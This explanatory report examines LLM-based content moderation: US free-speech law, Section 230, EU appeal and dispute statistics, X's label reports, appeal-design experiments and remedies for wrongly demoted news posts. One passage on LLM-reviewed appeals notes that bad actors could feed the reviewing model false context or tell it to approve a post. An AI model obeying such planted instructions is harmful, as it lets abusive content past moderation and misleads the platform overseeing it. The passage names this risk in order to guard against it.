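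The opinion left open the case of a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the platform's own standards. In X's For You feed, Phoenix predicts users' reactions, but the visibility filter also applies X's own rules.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that when people write a rule and an algorithm carries it out, the choice is still theirs. But she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice at all if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove hateful content, leaving an LLM to determine what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito had a similar doubt about algorithms that make decisions their own programmers can't explain. Neither justice answered the question, and the Court has not settled it.

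Who answers for a decision might depend on the policy prompt. If Meta writes ten pages on threats, with an exception for quotations in news reports, a label that follows them applies Meta's policy. If the whole prompt is "remove hateful posts", most of the policy comes from the base model. Real prompts fall between these two, and the same prompt can be specific about arson threats but vague about satire.

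A good reply to Barrett's doubt is that the publisher who employed Mr. Gates didn't review each wire story either, and nobody would say the newspaper had therefore stopped expressing itself. An owner who tests several models, picks one and keeps it after seeing its decisions has also made a choice. The comparison is weaker if the owner never looked at the results, or if the supplier changed the model without the owner noticing.

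If an LLM's labels are the platform's speech, a law forcing the platform to restore the clerk story would probably be unconstitutional, and a duty to explain each demotion could also be challenged as a burden on that speech. If the labels aren't the platform's speech, states could regulate them more freely. They could require explanations like those European law requires, but they could also order platforms to promote views that the state's politicians favour.

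### Are platforms editors?

Platforms have a fair claim to be editors. They write and enforce standards and arrange posts, and a feed without selection would mostly be spam. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A state that could order a platform to carry certain posts would have much the same power over what the public reads.

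Critics of treating platforms as editors object that the companies claim an editor's freedom in some court cases while denying an editor's responsibility in others. An editor reads what the paper prints and answers for it. Mr. Gates's newspaper could be sued for a libel in a wire story it chose to run. A US platform generally can't be sued for a user's libel, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that platforms aren't the publishers of what others post. Platforms also accept nearly everything without reading it first, and give each reader a different selection.

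In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals reasoned from *Moody* that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in a case about Facebook's algorithm.

The Third Circuit's approach could be bad for news, although its consistency is appealing. A platform that may be liable for what it recommends, but not for what it leaves out, has an incentive to lower its classifier's threshold and demote anything that quotes a threat. Congress passed Section 230 partly to avoid the opposite incentive, to moderate too little, after a court held that moderating users' posts made a company liable for them.

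EU law mostly leaves open whether a platform is an editor. A platform isn't liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, and doesn't lose that protection by looking for them in good faith. In return, it must give users reasons and a complaint procedure, and respect the "freedom and pluralism of the media". This approach seems better for reporters, who need to know what happened to a story and get a wrong decision corrected, whether or not the platform is an editor. But a platform can still have bad rules, as long as it applies them carefully and explains them.

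### The company that supplied the model

The duties in the DSA fall on the platform, even if another company built the model that misclassified a post. When Meta ran its moderation on Gemini, Meta, not Google, owed European users an explanation under these articles. Users therefore don't have to find out whose model classified their post. A platform also can't excuse a wrongful demotion by blaming its supplier, because the platform chose the model, wrote the prompt and set the threshold.

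But some errors begin with the supplier, and a few suppliers serve many platforms. Wisniak warns that a handful of base models now shape public debate with almost no democratic accountability. Wisniak also cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which AI companies, like other businesses, have a responsibility to respect human rights. The principles aren't binding, so the reporter can't enforce them.

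The EU's AI Act creates a firmer duty, but only between companies. The supplier of a general-purpose model must normally give businesses that build on it documentation of what the model can and can't do. The Act doesn't list ordinary content moderation among its high-risk uses, so the stricter rules for those uses, including a person's right to an explanation, don't apply when a platform demotes a post.

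Suppliers can reasonably object to answering for every use of their models. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a platform will use it to judge threats in Tigrinya, and may not even know who has downloaded a free model. Making the developer liable for each wrongful label could lead it to forbid use of the model for moderation, or to train the model to flag everything doubtful.

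It would be fairer to hold each company responsible for what it controls. The platform would answer to the reporter for the decision, and the supplier would answer to the platform for known faults and for changes to the model. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which a model mistakes quoted threats for real ones. Only the platform can see which stories lost readers, but it has to learn from the supplier what changed. A contract could require the supplier to announce each update and keep the old version available for a month, so the platform can run both on the same news posts before it switches.

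## Appeal records and trials: which errors get caught

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that had made them, and the platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them.

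Maynard's total includes online shops such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5% of disputed decisions. Neither total separates decisions by LLMs from those by older classifiers or people, so they can't show whether LLMs have made wrongful restrictions more or less common.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users appealed, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, its reviewers may be less willing to reverse them, or more of its appeals may come from people who know they broke the rules. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, also depends on who appeals and who judges the appeal.

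Suppose a platform demotes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If it notifies one author in five, 2,000 authors of acceptable posts know about the demotion. If 5% of them appeal and half of those win, the platform restores 50 posts.

The platform also notifies 18,000 authors whose posts did break a rule. If 1% of them appeal and all lose, there are 280 appeals in total and the overturn rate is 18%. If 5% appeal and all lose, the total rises to 1,000 and the overturn rate falls to 5%, even though the platform is equally accurate in both cases.

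Of the 10,000 wrongly demoted posts, 9,950 stay demoted. This table shows how many the platform would restore if it changed only one step.

| Change | Posts restored |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Reviewers get every appeal right | 100 |
| The platform tells every author | 250 |
| Every author who is told appeals | 1,000 |

Failure to notify excludes the most authors, 8,000 of the 10,000, and a platform could fix it without anyone's cooperation. Until it does, even a perfect appeal form and perfect reviewers could restore only 2,000 posts. The appeal step has proportionally more room for improvement, since 95% of the authors who reach it go no further, but no platform can make everyone appeal, and many authors will reasonably decide that one post isn't worth the trouble.

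Even if the platform notified every author whose post was demoted, 9,750 wrongly demoted posts would remain demoted at the current appeal rate. To correct most of its mistakes, a platform therefore has to use successful appeals to find similar posts whose authors never appealed.

Delay reduces the benefit further. If the platform restores the 50 posts after a day, and interest halves every six hours as in the earlier example, together they regain only about as many readers as three posts would have had without removal.

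### What Europe's dispute bodies have found

Few people take disputes to the independent bodies set up under the DSA. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. But these bodies publish much more about their cases than the platforms do.

The fullest record is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, and about 12,400 of them were eligible. It decided nearly 10,300. Its chief executive, Hughes (2026), reports in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that its total since opening in late 2024 had passed 30,000 disputes by June.

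Users won 88% of the year's decisions, but most of those wins are not evidence of moderation errors. In 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. In the 2,907 cases where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes across the EU, a figure that probably includes default rulings too.

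The 59% combines two opposite mistakes, since the Centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a reported post up. Only 20 of the reviewed removals came under the rules on violence and crime, which a platform would probably apply to the clerk story. The Centre overturned 12 of those 20, but the sample is far too small to show how platforms treat quoted threats. The Centre began accepting disputes about demotion only in March 2026, so its record can't yet show how many demotions are wrong.

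Appeals Centre Europe doesn't give overturn rates by language, but it does report on disputes that two campaign groups brought over hate speech platforms had left up. The Centre sided with digiQ, whose cases were mostly in Slovak, 84% of the time and with the Polish association NEVER AGAIN 64% of the time, compared with 70% for all disputes over hate speech left up. The groups chose which posts to dispute, so the gap between them may reflect their choices more than how well the platforms handle Slovak and Polish. Still, most of digiQ's cases involved posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all, which suggests that Slovak speakers need more moderation as well as more careful moderation. Slovak speakers also have to fill in the Centre's form in one of seven other languages.

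Winning a dispute may change nothing, because the platform may not carry out the decision. Three campaign groups, including digiQ and NEVER AGAIN, had obtained more than 1,000 decisions between them, and the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks this more closely. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are useful, but the Meta figure does not help that case.

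*Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) found no significant difference in outcomes by language in 147 Oversight Board decisions from 2020 to 2025. Cases in English more often ended in a summary decision, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board takes an interest, while cases in other languages more often went to a full panel. Only 72 cases could be used to model the outcomes of full reviews, and 75 of the 147 decisions didn't state the language of the post, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also provides little evidence about people who never reach the Board, and few appeals come from sub-Saharan Africa or the Asia-Pacific region.

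### Errors that needed outside help

Meta removed an Urdu-language newspaper's post about the Taliban even though the company's rules allowed news reports on terrorist organisations. The newspaper appealed, and a second human reviewer repeated the mistake. Meta then queued the post for High-Impact False Positive Override, a system for finding wrongful removals. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, and none of them reviewed the post. Meta restored it after the Oversight Board took the case.

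In April 2025 Facebook disabled the account of the Leicester Gazette, a small news cooperative in England. The trade publication Press Gazette wrote about it and contacted Meta, which restored the account within days and called the decision an error (Tobitt, 2025). Most residents who run a neighbourhood page couldn't count on a journalist to intervene.

Even an obvious mistake can be slow to fix. Facebook twice took down the group of Hundred Heroines, a British charity for women photographers, accusing it of promoting drugs. Facebook's AI tools had apparently misclassified the charity as an organisation promoting heroin. The second appeal took more than a month, according to Bakare (2025) in The Guardian. Facebook had restored the group after the first takedown, evidently without fixing the cause of the error.

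None of these accounts shows that an LLM made the mistake, and people made the one about the Taliban. A modern LLM should easily tell heroines from heroin, but replacing the classifier doesn't fix the appeal process, and complaints about appeals have continued. In July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quoted Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal. The next month, *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (Pinsof and York, 2026) called for an appeals system "that doesn't depend on insider access".

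### X's monthly report on labels

X has started to address the notification problem with a tool called Under the Hood, which it announced in August 2026 alongside its ranking code. The tool lets users download a list of labels that may have limited the reach of their account and posts in the previous month.

The pilot is small. X randomly chose accounts that were at least a year old, and a user must have posted at least ten times in the month the report covers. This excludes a resident who joined X to write about the recount, or one who posts twice a month.

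Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes the checker's report on the blogger's own account. X's high-recall spam classifier had labeled two of the account's 383 posts from July, and the report listed the effect as "Post hidden from recommendations to non-followers." The account itself had no labels.

The report didn't identify the two posts. If the newspaper got a similar report, the reporter would learn that two of the month's stories had lost reach among people who don't follow the paper, but not whether the clerk story was one of them, so couldn't write a useful complaint. X also generated the July report on 8 August, between eight and 38 days after the posts went up, but its For You feed drops most posts after about two days.

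Some demotions may not appear at all, since the code can score a reply zero without adding a label. If X ever showed authors the reasons behind those scores, the explanations might be hard to follow, because Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the software keeps only the last 500 characters of any reason it stores with a reply's score.

According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give an LLM the published code and their own data and ask what is affecting their posts. That may help people who can't read the raw data file, but an LLM can't work out from a monthly total which post got the label.

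Roboin Blog suspects, plausibly, that X left out the details to prevent abuse. A spammer who learned which two of 383 messages had triggered the classifier would reuse the wording of the other 381. X could keep giving only monthly totals for spam but identify the post when the label involves a judgment that an honest author might dispute, such as violent speech. The current tool still improves on what most platforms offer, because it reveals restrictions that people had no other way to confirm.

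### Three experiments on contesting decisions

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, ran an online experiment that compared several designs for appealing an automated moderation decision with no appeal. None of the designs made participants see the decision as fairer, the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or themselves as more in control.

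In their written appeals, many participants disputed the particular decision, but some objected to the platform's inconsistency, to the use of automation or to moderation itself. Users can't raise these broader objections on a form limited to whether a post was wrongly labelled. The experiment measured how people felt about appeals, so it doesn't show how many errors each design would correct.

In a follow-up, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro and colleagues held design workshops with people from communities with bad experiences of moderation. Participants wanted their communities represented in the process, better communication and more compassion. They know the problem well, but nobody tested their suggestions on a platform.

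Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested *AppealMod*, a system that asked people banned from a Reddit community to answer extra questions before a volunteer moderator would see their appeal. For four months, they randomly assigned appeals in a community of more than 29 million members to either *AppealMod* or the community's existing process.

Most people gave up when they saw the questions. Moderators had to review only 30% of the initial appeals, and less than 10% of those with toxic wording. They still granted about as many appeals as in the control group, so the extra effort mostly discouraged people whose appeals would have failed.

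This is the best available evidence that a platform can protect its reviewers from large numbers of bad appeals without turning away many good ones. It may not hold for people writing in a second language, who could have a good case but abandon a long form. Losing their appeals might not visibly change the number that succeed. The result also may not apply to the demotion of a single post, because the test covered bans, which are worth more effort to reverse. And spammers can now use an LLM to answer any number of questions with almost no effort.

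Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) tried to change the labels themselves. Ordinary classifiers learn the majority view of the people who label their training examples, so minority views are lost. *Jury Learning* lets a moderator choose the make-up of a jury, for example by reserving half of its twelve seats for women or some of them for Black people. A model trained on individual ratings by more than 17,000 people predicts how annotators who fit the description would rate a comment, and the software combines these predictions into a verdict.

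In the study, the juries that moderators of online communities chose were diverse, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Those labels depended on whose opinion counted, so the changes don't show that the old labels were wrong. Platforms usually decide whose opinion counts without disclosing their choice.

The method would be useful for reclaimed slurs, on which the annotators in Chance and colleagues' study often disagreed. A platform could send comments that split the jury seven to five to a human reviewer instead of treating the majority as correct. But the jurors are simulated, and the model needs many real ratings from a group before it can imitate that group's judgments. A platform without labelled posts in Tigrinya therefore can't simulate Tigrinya-speaking jurors.

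### What the Oversight Board has been asked to recommend

The Oversight Board inquiry that opened on 1 October 2026 covers appeals as well as accuracy. The Board asked the public how platforms should explain LLM decisions to users, how appeal and review should work, and how to test and audit the systems. It wants to write guidance for the whole industry. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta has to respond to its policy recommendations without having to adopt them, and other companies don't have to respond at all.

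The Board's early access to Meta's system is confidential, so outsiders will be able to check the Board's conclusions only against the evidence it can publish. The Board's co-chairs have already asked Meta to release its test results. In March, Aswad and colleagues called for regular audits of how the models perform in practice, with results for different cultures and conflict zones.

In its submission, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is mainly concerned with abuse that the models miss. Its example is the juice box emoji, which some users post as a code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews." CyberWell also warns that people add jokes and disclaimers to get hateful posts past moderation. An exception for news could be exploited in the same way by someone who wants to threaten the clerk, writes, "Somebody told me the clerk's house should burn,"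 and claims to be reporting.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published eight recommendations in July, before the inquiry opened. It wants automation to help human moderators rather than replace them. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation, check their outside suppliers, and audit their systems for bias, especially in low-resource languages and conflict zones. EFF also wants users to be able to add context to their appeals, and a person to decide each appeal promptly. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour particular views.

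Having people decide every appeal would be affordable at current volumes. If each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's tally took a person three minutes, the work would take about 2.3 million hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers for six months across all the large platforms. Meta alone had about 15,000 reviewers a few years ago. The cost would rise steeply if platforms also told people about every demotion, which is one reason to combine better notices with something like AppealMod's questions.

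### Which remedy fits which error

A successful appeal shows that a decision was wrong, but not why. The platform could find out with little effort by running variants of the restored post through the same classifier. Suppose the clerk story scored 0.83 on the resident's neighbourhood page. If the same words score 0.81 from a newspaper and 0.84 when the threatened official belongs to the other party, the classifier probably misreads quoted threats in general. If they score 0.30 from the newspaper, the classifier is scoring the story higher because a resident posted it rather than a news outlet. If a trivial change, such as a different street name, lowers the score to 0.20, the error was close to random.

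Different remedies suit these errors, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Remedy | Errors it suits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each appeal | One-off mistakes | In wide use, but nobody publishes how many errors remain |
| A second LLM reviews each appeal | One-off mistakes that the two models don't share | Used in review queues; no published trial on appeals |
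| Extra questions for appellants | None directly, but it frees reviewers' time | Randomised trial on Reddit |
| Simulated juries | Labels that ignore a minority's view | Tested with moderators, not on a live platform |
| Matched-pair tests | Bias for or against a group, speaker or outlet | Researchers have run them on several systems |
| Audits by language | High error rates hidden by an average | Done for older systems and with samples of posts; not published for Meta's new one |
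| Reviewers from the community | Misread dialect, slurs and local insults | Small studies |
| Published policy prompts | Missing exceptions and vague rules | Only proposed |
| Rechecking after a model change | Old mistakes that a new model can recognise | Only proposed, though Meta has rechecked some removals |

Individual review is good at catching random mistakes, which the reviewer is unlikely to repeat, but poor at catching errors that rest on an assumption the reviewer shares, such as that only recognised outlets publish news.

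A second LLM has the same weakness, since different models often make the same mistakes. But it would also have the author's explanation, which the first model lacked. A sentence such as "This is a quotation from a voicemail the clerk received" may be enough for the model to correct the error within seconds. Bad actors could also use the explanation to give the model false context or tell it to approve the post. A platform could test both effects by sending a random sample of appeals to an LLM and to a fluent reviewer, with and without the author's explanation.

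Matched pairs are the cheapest way to check for biased labels. A few hundred pairs cost almost nothing to run, and the platform can rerun them whenever it changes a model, prompt or threshold. But they reveal only the biases somebody thought to test for, so reporters and speakers of the languages concerned should help write them. Audits with real posts can uncover problems nobody anticipated, but fluent judges have to read thousands of posts. If the judges disagree, the platform should report the disagreement rather than just the majority vote.

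A platform could publish its policy prompt's definitions and exceptions for contested subjects, such as hate speech, threats and news, while keeping its clues for detecting spam private. This would let people criticize the policy without helping spammers. The platform would need to test any revised wording on both acceptable and violating posts, because added definitions can make a model more lenient towards abusive posts as well as acceptable ones.

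A platform can look for old errors when it changes models, as Meta reportedly did in moving from Gemini to Muse Spark. Suppose it demoted 60,000 posts for violent speech in the past month, and the new model labels 3,000 of them differently. At two minutes each, people could check those 3,000 in 100 hours. They should also check a few hundred random posts that both models labeled the same way, since the two models may share some errors. Most of the restored posts would come back too late to reach their readers, but the people who wrote them would have their records cleared, and the platform would learn which errors to look for in new posts.

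Users can abuse the complaint process. Platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for making manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of those suspensions, according to Maynard. YouTube may receive unusually many unfounded complaints. But it also rejects most appeals, and if some of those rejections are wrong, a reporter who keeps contesting the same mistake could be mistaken for someone abusing the process. Platforms should at least have a person review the case before they suspend a news outlet for complaining.

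### Faster review for news

Preventing the wrongful demotion of a news story is better than correcting it on appeal, because appeals are slow. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days per decision, which is quick for a legal dispute but too slow for a story about a recount the next day. A platform could have a person review flagged posts that appear to be journalism before reducing their reach. EU law already gives recognised media outlets advance notice in many cases, and Meta promised Brazil's presidential campaigns a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on their advertising accounts. Nobody has published a trial of either arrangement.

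Two hours would be a reasonable limit. If the platform demoted the story before reviewing it, 79% of the story's audience would still be to come after two hours, assuming the same six-hour half-life. If the platform left the post up during review, an innocent story would lose none of its audience, but a real threat disguised as news would reach 21% of its potential audience. The platform might therefore make an exception for posts that give a home address or call for immediate violence.

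The cost of reviewing flagged news posts depends more on the number of languages than on the number of posts. Suppose a platform flags 3,000 apparent news posts a day and each takes three minutes to review. Nineteen people working eight-hour shifts could review them all if each person could read every language. But keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes at least four full-time people per language, so covering 100 languages would take at least 400 people, many of whom would be waiting for something to review. A platform could share reviewers with other companies or keep them on call, though a freelance Welsh speaker may not be available at night.

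The rule also has to cover posts that no one reviews before the deadline. If they return to normal reach, a group could flood the queue with fake news posts until real threats get through unreviewed. Limiting the fast queue to accounts with a good record would make that harder, but it would exclude the resident with a new account. If unreviewed posts stay demoted, the deadline has little effect in any language with too few reviewers. Such a deadline would not have helped the Urdu newspaper, whose post was already waiting in a queue meant for urgent mistakes.
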